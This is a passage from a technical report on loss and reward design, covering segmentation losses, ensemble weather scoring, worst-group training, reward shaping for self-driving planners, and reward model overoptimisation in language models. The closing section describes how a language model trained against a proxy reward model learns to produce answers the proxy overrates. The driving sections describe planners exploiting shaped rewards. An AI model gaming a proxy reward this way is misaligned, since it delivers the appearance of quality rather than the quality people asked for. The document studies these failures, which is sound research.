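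*Marginal Thresholding in Noisy Image Segmentation* (2023) shows that, in general, applying the right threshold to the ideal cross-entropy solution gives the ideal Dice solution. The paper recommends cross-entropy because it trains more stably and its probabilities are useful in themselves. In the example, the Dice model is certain about pixels that belong to the lesion only 40% of the time. The $-p$ loss made language models miscalibrated in the same way.

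The theorem assumes that training has found the best solution. A network that has learned almost nothing about small lesions won't produce useful probabilities to threshold, and with little training data that may be the more serious problem. Still, a fair comparison between the two losses should tune the threshold for each.

### Counting lesions instead of pixels

Dice loss also pools all the voxels in a scan, so it can be low even when a model misses most of the lesions. If a scan has one lesion of 10,000 voxels and ten of 20 voxels each, a model that outlines the large one perfectly and misses the other ten has a Dice loss of about 0.01. *Learning to Look Closer* (Bouteille, Jaus and colleagues, 2025) shows a prediction for a real brain scan that finds only 3 of 16 lesions but has a loss close to zero.

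They tested a loss that counts every lesion equally. It assigns each voxel to the nearest lesion, computes a combined Dice and cross-entropy loss within each resulting region, and averages the results. They added this to the combined Dice and cross-entropy loss computed over the whole scan. For a fair comparison, they used nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation framework, with nearly all its default settings, on five sets of brain scans.

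With the new loss, the model found 51% of the smallest quarter of brain metastases (tumours that have spread from elsewhere in the body), up from 38%, while the overall overlap stayed at 0.675. The new loss did not help with the smallest quarter of microbleeds, of which the model found 25%, compared with 26% before.

On scans of gliomas, another kind of brain tumour, the share of lesions found rose from 45% to 53%, but the share of marked lesions that were real fell from 77% to 5%. Bouteille and colleagues attribute this to the design of the loss. If the model misses one of five lesions, a fifth of the per-lesion score is as bad as possible, but a small false alarm near a large tumour only slightly lowers the score for that tumour's region. The glioma scans often contain one large tumour with tiny labelled spots nearby, which may be labelling errors, so the model learned to mark many such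 spots. The researchers suggest that false alarms may be less harmful than missed lesions because a radiologist can check them. That is plausible for a modest increase in false alarms, but much less so when 19 of every 20 marks are false.

The length of training also affected the result. On scans of white-matter damage, the new loss looked slightly worse than the ordinary one after the default 1,000 passes over the data. After 150 passes, both losses did better on the per-lesion score, with the new one at 0.535 and the ordinary one at 0.496.

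Scans without a lesion need separate treatment. If every $y_i$ is zero, the Dice loss is 1 for any false alarm, whether it covers ten voxels or ten thousand, so shrinking the false alarm does not lower the loss. *Generalizable automated ischaemic stroke lesion segmentation with vision transformers* (2025) adds a false-alarm penalty that applies only to scans from a control group.

### Why squared error blurs weather forecasts

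A weather model trained on squared error has a different problem, because forecasting the average outcome minimizes its loss. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, dropping 40 mm of rain on one and leaving the other dry. A forecast that picks one town is right half the time and wrong by 40 mm in both towns the other half, so its squared error averages 800 per town. A forecast of 20 mm for both towns is always wrong, but its squared error is 400 per town.

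Suppose a storm will drop 40 mm of rain on one of ten towns, each equally likely to be hit. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 4 mm in every town, although that outcome never happens. If the flood warning level is 30 mm, the model never issues a warning, even though one town is certain to need one. The more towns the storm could hit, the lower the forecast for each. Since a storm's position is harder to predict further ahead, longer-range forecasts are smoother and have weaker extremes.

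The same averaging put an atom halfway between its two possible positions. More data helps only if it makes the storm's position more predictable; otherwise, even a perfectly trained model still predicts 20 mm.

### Scoring a whole ensemble

Forecasters deal with this uncertainty by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each describe one possible outcome. To train one, they need a loss that compares a distribution of forecasts with the single outcome that occurred. Many recent models use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) defines as

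$$\text{CRPS}(F, x) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{z \ge x\}\right]^2 dz$$

For rainfall, $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of at most $z$ millimetres, $x$ is the amount that fell, and $\mathbf{1}\{z \ge x\}$ is 1 when $z$ is at least $x$ and 0 otherwise. For an ensemble with members $x_1, \ldots, x_N$, this equals

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |x_i - x| \;-\; \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j} |x_i - x_j|$$

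The first term pulls the members towards the outcome, and the second rewards them for differing from one another. In the storm example, consider an ensemble for one town with half its members at 40 mm and half at 0. Whether the town gets 40 mm or none, the first term is 20 and the second is 10, so the score is 10. If every member predicts 20 mm, the score is 20. If every member predicts 40 mm, the score is 0 or 40, with an average of 20. The ensemble that represents the true uncertainty has the best (lowest) score. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) notes that, in general, the expected score is lowest only when the members follow the same distribution as the weather.

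With one member, the CRPS is the absolute error, which is lowest on average when the forecast is the median. If rain has a 30% chance, the median forecast is a dry day. Training therefore rewards realistic spread only if the model produces at least two members at a time. Small ensembles need a further correction because the sum over pairs includes each member's zero distance from itself. For two members, this halves the measured spread on average. The "fair" CRPS divides this sum by $2N(N-1)$ instead of $2N^2$, and its average does not depend on ensemble size, as *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) explains.

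AIFS-CRPS, an ensemble model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, is named after this loss. *Swift* (2025) uses the loss alongside a more general generative objective, which can produce varied forecasts but has no mechanism for matching their spread to the real uncertainty. *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* (Ephrati and Woodfield, 2025) used the loss in a smaller experiment to train forecasts of Lorenz '96, a simplified chaotic system, and got ensembles that were both accurate and sharp.

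### What the score does for extremes

The CRPS removes the incentive to predict the average, but rare extremes still contribute little to it. Suppose a town has a 1% chance of 100 mm of rain and otherwise stays dry. A forecast with the correct probabilities has an average score of 0.99, while one that gives the rain zero probability has an average score of 1.00, which is about 1% worse. Under cross-entropy, the second forecast would have an infinite loss the first time it rained. A better average CRPS is therefore weak evidence that a model predicts extremes well, and a test has to score them separately.

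Giving more weight to days when a flood occurred would distort the probabilities. If those days count ten times as much, the model minimises its loss by giving a 1% event a probability of about 9%. This may be acceptable for deciding when to issue a warning, but users would need to know that the stated probability no longer matched how often floods occur.

A safer change is to weight the integral by rainfall amount, so that errors above 50 mm, say, count more than errors below it. Whatever the weight at each $z$, the expected squared gap is still lowest at the true probability, so the true distribution remains a minimum. For an imperfect model, training then puts more emphasis on getting heavy rain right. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) addresses the same problem of making forecasts reliable for extremes during training. Another approach is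 to leave the loss alone and change how the forecast combines the ensemble's members. *Power Ensemble Aggregation for Improved Extreme Event AI Prediction* (2025) does this with a model trained on the CRPS.

The score also usually treats each place separately. If two towns each have a 50% chance of flooding, an ensemble in which both flood or neither does gets the same score as one in which exactly one floods. An emergency service with enough boats for one town could cope with the second case, but not with both towns flooding. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) reports that a model can still learn realistic joint patterns from training on separate places. The loss does not guarantee this, so it must depend partly on the network's design.

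### Training for the worst group

Rare cases sometimes form a group that people can identify in advance. CelebA, a standard data set of celebrity photographs, has labels for hair colour and gender. Of the 162,770 photographs in its training set, 1,387, or 0.9%, show blond men. A classifier that never calls a man blond is wrong on all of them, but this barely affects its average error.

Such a shortcut can even minimize average loss. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a class of simple models, that relying on a misleading feature can lower average test loss when the test data contain the same correlation as the training data.

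Worst-group training replaces the overall average with the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. The standard method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. In the opening example, it would prefer model Y, whose worst failure rate is 1.1%, to model X, whose worst is 50%.

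However, Group DRO uses no information about how harmful each error is. If one group consists of photographs so blurred that no model can get below a 20% error rate, the method puts little weight on reducing another group's error from 15% to 5%, even if the second group's errors are the dangerous ones.

### Why weights fade in large networks

Giving blond men more weight may not remove the need for a new method, because the effect of example weights fades when a network can fit all its training data.

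A short calculation shows why. When a classifier gets an example right by a margin $m$, its cross-entropy loss is roughly $e^{-sm}$, where $s$ is the overall scale of its outputs. Giving the example a weight $w$ changes this to

$$w\,e^{-sm} = e^{-s\left(m - \frac{\ln w}{s}\right)}$$

The weight has the same effect as moving the example closer to the decision boundary by $\ln w / s$. With a weight of 256, that distance is 5.5 when $s = 1$ but only 0.055 when $s = 100$. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by increasing $s$, so the weight matters less and less. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a formal theory of this effect.

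Byrd and Lipton saw this when they trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with relative class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. After 1,000 passes over the data, the weights had no clear relation to how often the network answered "dog". Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as networks with the same weight but different random starting points (78%). Removing examples of one class did change the predictions, as did combining the weights with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that limits the growth of $s$. With regularisation, though, engineers had to tune the strength of the penalty as well as the class weights to get the effect they wanted.

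The effect of weighting can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, the most strongly weighted versions needed more than 100 passes through the training data to settle. Engineers usually stop after three or four, so weights may still work in ordinary fine-tuning.

### Larger models and the smallest group

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks of different widths on CelebA and gave the four groups equal total weight. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. The widest networks fitted all the training data and had lower average error, but their worst-group error was above 60%.

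They think large networks tend to learn solutions that require memorising fewer examples. A network that uses gender as a clue to hair colour has to memorise the blond men, who are few. A network that relies on hair colour itself has to memorise every photograph in which the hair is hard to judge, and these occur in all four groups. When the misleading clue is clearer than the real one, relying on it leaves fewer examples to memorise.

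This explanation suggests that throwing away most of the data could help. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, leaving 3.4% of the photographs. The exceptions were then as numerous as the examples that fit the clue, so memorising them no longer had an advantage. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, both lower than those of the narrow network trained on all the data with weights. On balanced data, larger networks also did better on the worst group, so scale was harmful only when the data was unbalanced.

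### When balancing does as well

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared these remedies on four benchmarks, two of images and two of text. The researchers tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. They started from pretrained networks and chose when to stop training by checking worst-group accuracy on separate data.

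| Method | CelebA | MultiNLI | Average of all four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 79.7% | 67.6% | 73.5% |
| Sampling small groups more often | 84.3% | 69.6% | 78.4% |
| Cutting large groups to the size of the smallest | 85.6% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 78.0% | 80.5% |

Group DRO leads only when the average includes MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts another. Without that benchmark, cutting down the large groups gives the best average, 82.2% compared with 81.3% for group DRO. Cutting down the groups is also about seven times faster, because the model trains on less data.

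How the researchers chose the final model mattered more than which training method they used. Choosing by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered the score by 15.6 points for plain training and 14.9 for group DRO, while the two methods differ by only 7 points in the table. A team that can't afford to label groups throughout its training data may therefore get much of the benefit by labelling a smaller set and using it to decide when to stop training.

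Cutting the data can also backfire. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced classes instead of groups, which requires no group labels. Most photographs in Waterbirds, a test of telling land birds from water birds, show land birds. Removing some of these to balance the classes also removed many of the few that show a land bird over water, and accuracy on the worst group fell. On CelebA, where the rare group belongs to the smaller class, cutting the larger class helped. Giving the smaller class more weight, or sampling it more often, helped at first, but accuracy on the worst group collapsed during long training. In these experiments, larger pretrained models generally did better on the worst group, but only when the researchers balanced the classes suitably.

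### Recent tests on pretrained models

Newer results suggest that worst-group training can still make a large difference. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 41.7% with plain training and 74.5% with group DRO, but average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 78.9%. Whether group DRO is an improvement here depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as it did for models X and Y.

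*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tests networks pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. Plain fine-tuning reached 45% to 49% on the worst group, depending on which parameters it changed, and a worst-group objective reached 67% to 73%. The best result came from changing only 0.016% of the parameters. A model that can change so little may be unable to memorise the exceptions, which would keep the group weights effective. That can't be the whole explanation, because the worst-group objective also gained 21 points when training changed the entire network.

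Language models also benefit. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), group DRO lowered the loss of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A refined version, which raises weights only for groups with unusually high loss and limits how far they can rise, cut the average group loss by a further 34%. The gains were largest at this model size. These results are consistent with the experiments on fading weights, which concern networks that have fitted all their training data.

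*Contextures* (2025), however, cites a large earlier study in which reweighting did no better than plain training on most real data sets. Reweighting had apparently looked better in previous comparisons because plain training was not tuned well enough. The same problem exaggerated the differences between preference losses.

Scale in pretraining is not a reliable substitute for any of these methods. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that match images with text. In one test, the models had to tell whether a picture showed a city car or a country car, when the background and a nearby object may both be misleading. Model size had almost no correlation with accuracy on the worst group (0.05), compared with 0.68 for accuracy on ImageNet. Among models that differed only in size, the larger ones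 were on average 4.2 points less accurate on the worst group, though about as many improved as got worse.

The training data mattered more. The correlation between the amount of data and worst-group accuracy was 0.41. Models trained on a carefully filtered set of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7%, against 54.1% for an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering. That may overstate the effect of filtering, because the two averages cover different network designs. But models trained on filtered and larger sets also tended to do better when the design stayed the same.

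Adding difficult examples during fine-tuning can also help. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on images with many kinds of misleading clue. Both models got better at handling kinds they had not seen in training, but did worse on ordinary images.

Nearly all the successful methods depend on someone knowing which groups to look for. Idrissi and colleagues also tested a method that trains without group labels. It trains a model briefly, treats the examples the model gets wrong as the neglected cases, and repeats them in a second round of training. Its average worst-group accuracy was 74.1%, barely above the 73.5% of plain training, and it still used group labels to choose the final model.

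## Simple and detailed rewards for self-driving cars

Most driving is uneventful, so a program that learns by copying human drivers gets few examples of the situations where a mistake would do the most harm. Reinforcement learning lets a designer score a collision directly, but the designer must then decide what else to score.

### Imitation with and without a safety reward

A driving model can learn to imitate drivers using the same loss as a language model. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu et al., 2022) used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. Its simplest method divided steering and acceleration into 217 combinations and trained a network with cross-entropy to predict which one the driver chose.

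Copying good drivers has a weakness that more data of the same kind may not fix. Good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so the data contain few examples of steering back from it. After a small error, the model is in an unfamiliar situation and is likely to make a larger one. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found that copying even 30 million examples was not enough to handle complex traffic. They altered recorded drives to create collisions and departures from the road, then added losses that penalised these events and encouraged progress, and the resulting model drove a real car.

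Lu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Waymo, added a reward to the imitation objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\ln \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the trained program that chooses an action $a$ in situation $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation. The reward $R$ is zero unless the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or of the road's edge. At 0.4 metres from another vehicle, for example, it is −0.6. The policy learns ordinary driving by imitation and relies on the reward in situations where there is little data.

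To find the hard cases, the team trained a classifier to predict which segments would lead to a collision or near miss. The results below are for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the segments. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road, and progress is relative to the human driver.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
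| Imitation by cross-entropy | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation inside a simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The combined method failed 38% less often than the better imitation method on the hardest segments. Across all segments, it did no better and drove a shorter distance. A team that tested on randomly sampled driving would have had no reason to add the reward. This is the usual problem with errors that are rare but serious.

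The choice of data also helped. Plain imitation trained on all the segments failed on 9.7% of the hardest ones. Training only on the hardest tenth cut this to 5.8%, while keeping all the data and adding the reward cut it to 3.7%. Doing both cut it to the 2.6% in the table.

The reward mainly improved the behavior it measured. In a sample of 40 failures from each method, the combined policy clipped objects 8 times and left the road twice, while imitation inside the simulator clipped objects 16 times and left the road 8 times. But the reward has no term for lanes, and seven of the combined policy's failures came from straying into another lane, compared with none for imitation.

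The reward has no term for progress either. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CaRL* that the best policy under this reward alone would be to stay parked if traffic reacted to the car. Lu's simulator replayed recorded traffic, which would drive into a stationary car, so even the policy trained only on the reward had to move. Training a driving policy without demonstrations requires a reward for progress.

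### Goals and hints

A reward can specify the goal, such as reaching the destination without a collision. It can also include hints about how to get there, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Researchers call adding these hints reward shaping. Hints are tempting because a drive may last thousands of steps, and a reward given only at the end makes it hard to tell which steps were good.

A hint can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints avoid this. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, which share its title, illustrate the problem with a bicycle that starts at the left of four positions in a row. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move between positions and earns 100 for moving from the last position to the goal. The best plan is to move right three times and then to the goal, for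 a total of 97.

Now the designer adds 3 points for every move to the right. A move right then earns 2 points and a move left still loses 1, so going right and then back earns 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat this forever. Riding to the goal earns 106 points, so the loop earns more after 107 rounds. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 when they rewarded a learning program for cycling towards a goal but did not penalise it for cycling away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

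The cure is to take the 3 points back whenever the bicycle moves left. A round trip then costs 2 points, exactly as it did before the hint. More generally, the designer gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole episode of $T$ steps, the hints add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] \;=\; \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

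because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The starting point fixes that number, and nothing the policy does can change it. Every policy's score shifts by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

The requirement that the potential be zero whenever an episode ends is easy to overlook in driving. Suppose the potential rises as the car nears its destination. If it stays high when the car crashes, the car keeps the reward it received for getting that far. Setting the potential to zero at the crash cancels that reward.

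Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, no other form of hint has this guarantee. Their theorem concerns which policy is best, not how quickly training finds it, and a misleading potential can slow learning down. In the terms used for post-training losses, these hints can change compute efficiency but not the ceiling for a perfect learner. The ideal potential, as Klassen notes, is the total future reward that the best policy would collect from each situation, though a designer who knew those totals would hardly need to train anything. With that potential, a best move earns zero on average and any worse move earns less, so the learner only has to look one step ahead.

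### Faults in published rewards

Researchers on self-driving cars have mostly used hints without the guarantee. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers and found hints in at least 13. Some rewards encouraged the car to steer straight or discouraged it from changing lanes. These habits are usually harmless, but a car should change lanes to get away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

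Knox and colleagues looked closely at ten of the papers, eight of which used hints. None of the eight separated the hints from the rest of the reward or discussed whether they were safe in Ng's sense. Knox and colleagues warn that a hint can speed up learning while, without the designer noticing, lowering the best performance training can reach. A short trial would then favour the worse reward.

They also checked whether each reward ranked outcomes sensibly by comparing two imagined cars, one that crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. Nearly anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards for which the team could calculate both scores gave the higher score to the crash.

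Invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per metre and subtracts 100 for a collision. On a trip of 1 kilometre, crashing halfway earns 400 points and staying parked earns none. Raising the penalty to 1,000 puts the two in the right order, since the crash now scores −500. But a successful trip scores 1,000, so driving beats parking whenever the car succeeds on more than one trip in three:

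$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1{,}000) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-500) = 0$$

One collision per kilometre is acceptable under this reward, according to the conversion Knox and colleagues use. The collision penalty would have to be about 100 million points to raise that threshold to 100,000 kilometres per collision.

They did this calculation for the nine published rewards and compared the results with accident statistics. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing game, where road standards don't apply, but the other eight were no better.

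One defence of a small collision penalty is that an untrained policy crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty would teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They object to keeping the early training reward unchanged and treating it as the definition of good driving. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

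### Why a car waited at green lights

Roach, published in 2021, became the most popular reinforcement-learning planner in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A planner decides how the car should move once other software has worked out what is around it. At every step, hand-written rules compute a desired speed, position and orientation, and Roach's reward gives points for matching them.

At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward at every step. Traffic lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Jaeger and colleagues found that Roach sometimes learned to stop at a green light and wait for it to turn red. If a light were red 90% of the time, a car that never moved would get at least 90% of the possible speed reward there, with no risk of hitting anything.

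A car that stands still is like the bicycle riding in a loop, except that it returns to the same situation at every step. Roach's reward repeatedly rewarded the car for this. Without discounting, a shaping reward of Ng's form would have given it zero, because the potential had not changed.

In many training runs, the habit eventually faded, though not completely. In one example, a fully trained policy slowed from 4 to 3 metres a second as it approached a green light, presumably still so that the light would turn red before it arrived, then sped up to 5 after passing it.

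The rules also limited how well Roach could drive. The reward trained it to drive at no more than 6 metres a second, about 22 kilometres an hour. Roach had to change lanes where a route-finding program had chosen in advance, without regard to traffic. If another car was in the way, Roach had to stop and wait, even on a highway, and it often failed to stop.

### CaRL's reward

CaRL, the planner that Jaeger and colleagues built at the University of Tübingen, gets its points from one source. The reward at step $t$ is

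$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod_i p_{t,i} \;-\; T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completed during that step. Over a whole route these percentages can add up to no more than 100, so there is no loop to exploit. The factors $p_{t,i}$ are soft penalties between 0 and 1, and $T$ is a deduction for certain serious infractions.

| Soft penalty | Factor |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or on the wrong side of the road | 0 |
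| Straying from the centre of the lane | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 on the lane marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Heading for a collision within a second | 0.5 |
| Breaking $n$ of six limits on comfort | $1 - n/12$ |

If the car completes 0.1% of the route in one step while driving 4 km/h too fast and heading for a collision, its reward for that step is $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5$, or 0.025. The collision and comfort factors then apply for another 500 steps, so one moment of bad driving reduces the car's reward for 50 seconds.

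Six infractions end the episode: hitting something, leaving the road, running a red light, failing to stop at a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. The car can then make no further progress. Hitting something or running a red light also incurs a one-point penalty.

Jaeger and colleagues say that a reward should specify what to do and not how to do it. Their own reward, CaRL, does not fully follow this principle, since it encourages staying near the centre of the lane, one of the hints that Knox and colleagues criticise. The important difference from Roach is that CaRL multiplies the terms of its reward instead of adding them. Under Roach's reward, a parked car that is well placed in its lane earns points for position and orientation at every step. The same car earns zero under CaRL, because its progress is zero and the other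 terms are multiplied by it.

### Larger batches and more driving

The team trained policies on both rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and varied the batch size, the number of simulator steps each update averages over. The score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction, up to a maximum of 100.

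| Batch size | Roach's detailed reward | CaRL's simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 34 | 21 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 38 |

At the smaller batch size, the hints in the detailed reward helped, and it clearly outperformed the simple reward. At the larger batch size, training on the detailed reward got stuck. On many routes the car did not drive at all, which earned it high rewards for position and orientation. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer.

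It is less clear why larger batches would cause this. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps removes random variation that would otherwise move the policy out of a mediocre solution. But for the same amount of driving, a batch four times as large also means a quarter as many updates, so a car that was just starting to accelerate might have improved with longer training.

Batch size matters because large batches let many simulators run in parallel. With the simple reward, the team went from 10 million samples and batches of 1,024 to 300 million samples and batches of 16,384. The score rose from 31 to 64, and the larger run took a week on one server with eight GPUs. The smaller run scored 31 rather than 38 because the team had meanwhile changed the policy's input, which now covered 78 metres ahead instead of 30 and showed the planned route only at intersections. These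 changes made learning harder with little data, as removing hints from the reward did, but the wider view was necessary for scores above 50.

CaRL scores 64 and the original Roach scores 22, but the reward directly accounts for only a little of that difference. Better training settings alone raised Roach's score from 22 to 34. With each reward at its best batch size, the simple reward scored 4 points higher, which is less than the spread between Roach's training runs. Most of the remaining gain came with scale. The argument for the simple reward is that it made this scale usable, though the two rewards were not compared directly at 300 million samples.

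### Where adding terms worked

The reward needed a second source of points in another simulator, nuPlan, which replays real traffic in 15-second scenes. A car that finished its route early could earn no more reward, and the team found that its policies drove aggressively and did less to avoid collisions. They fixed this by adding a constant bonus for every step without a serious infraction, which made up 60% of the total available reward. CaRL then scored 90.6 out of 100 in traffic that reacts to the car, the best result among purely learned planners in the comparison, while a rule-based planner scored 92.1.

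To beat the rules, the team gave up part of its own design. Comfort, keeping to the speed limit and not heading for a collision had multiplied the points for progress. The team now added points for them instead, in the proportions that nuPlan's scoring uses, and doubled the training to a billion samples. The score rose to 93.1. In CARLA, adding terms this way made results worse because the car could collect the extra points by not driving. In nuPlan, the car starts at the human driver's speed and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops, so it doesn't learn to collect points by standing still.

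GIGAFLOW, another planner from 2025, scored 93.8 on the same test after training on a trillion samples of driving against copies of itself. Jaeger and colleagues say that it uses several reward terms, with weights that vary at random during training, and that its designers choose the weights afterwards. They think this variation may be part of the reason GIGAFLOW needed a thousand times as many samples as CaRL. Its score still shows that a reward with many terms can scale, at least when the designers have a way to handle the trade-offs between them.

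### What the limits allow

A reward for route progress gives a car no reason to stop at a red light. CaRL stops because a hand-written rule ends the episode if it doesn't. Jaeger and colleagues report that without the lane-centre penalty, the car learns to drive but treats the whole road surface as one wide lane. The simple reward scaled well, and the eleven rules around it, several with hand-picked thresholds, supplied much of the safety. CaRL hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach did.

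Jaeger and colleagues describe the endings as a way to impose hard constraints. By the definitions in this report they are penalties, because enough progress can outweigh them. CaRL's reward has the same fault that Knox and colleagues' test found in most earlier rewards. Without discounting, a car that completes half its route perfectly and then crashes scores $50 - 1 = 49$, while a parked car scores 0.

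The price of a crash also depends on where it happens. Near the start it costs about 100 points, but with 1% of the route to go it costs only 2. Now suppose the car is stuck behind an obstacle halfway along. If it waits, the episode ends and it earns nothing more. If it tries to overtake and succeeds with probability $p$, it can expect up to

$$50p - (1-p)$$

further points, which is positive whenever $p$ is above 1 in 51. The reward would favour overtaking even with a 98% chance of a crash.

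The team kept the deduction for collisions small so that a car still learning would not be punished for starting to drive. Knox and colleagues anticipated this defence, and their answer that the deduction could rise as the driving improves applies here too. Lu and colleagues also propose enforcing safety as an explicit constraint in future work.

### From the simulator to the road

CaRL's score of 64 comes from 36 simulated routes of one to two kilometres, in towns where it had trained, with seven types of dangerous situation. The simulator gave it the exact positions and speeds of the vehicles and pedestrians around it. A real car has to estimate these from cameras and other sensors and will sometimes get them wrong. The team did not test CaRL on a real car.

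Even in these conditions, a rule-based planner called PDM-Lite did better, with a score of 73. It completed every route and hit other vehicles half as often as CaRL, though it drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 kilometres an hour compared with 16.4. The comparison favours PDM-Lite because it gets information from the simulator about which dangerous situation is coming and how it is set up, and its designers wrote special rules for some of these situations. No one can do that for every situation on real roads, so CaRL is expected to have an advantage there, but this has not yet been shown. CaRL's failures included missed highway exits and crashes in which another car ran a red light.

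The wider field has similar gaps. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, surveyed about 100 papers that used CARLA. They still list rewards that arrive too rarely, transfer from simulators to real cars, and safety guarantees among the unsolved problems.

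## What a reward for success leaves out in language models

Like CaRL's reward for progress, the simple rewards that train language models leave out much that matters for safety. A reward for a correct or well-liked answer doesn't measure how the model reached the answer or whether it was guessing. It also doesn't measure harm unless someone adds a term for it.

### Over-optimised reward models

No program can check whether a letter of condolence is good, so for open-ended requests developers usually train a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score higher. The score only approximates what people want, so the language model can learn to write answers that the reward model overrates.

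The classic measurements of this problem come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human comparisons are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used the labels to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then optimise a language model against a proxy and check its gold score at any point. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

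The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. Here the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later damage. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2 (invented values), the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the proxy picks from about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers to pick from, it is down to 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

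Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score and reduced its later decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely did better than chance. A larger language model did not help in the same way. The 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from training, but their scores peaked when the models were almost the same distance from their starting points.

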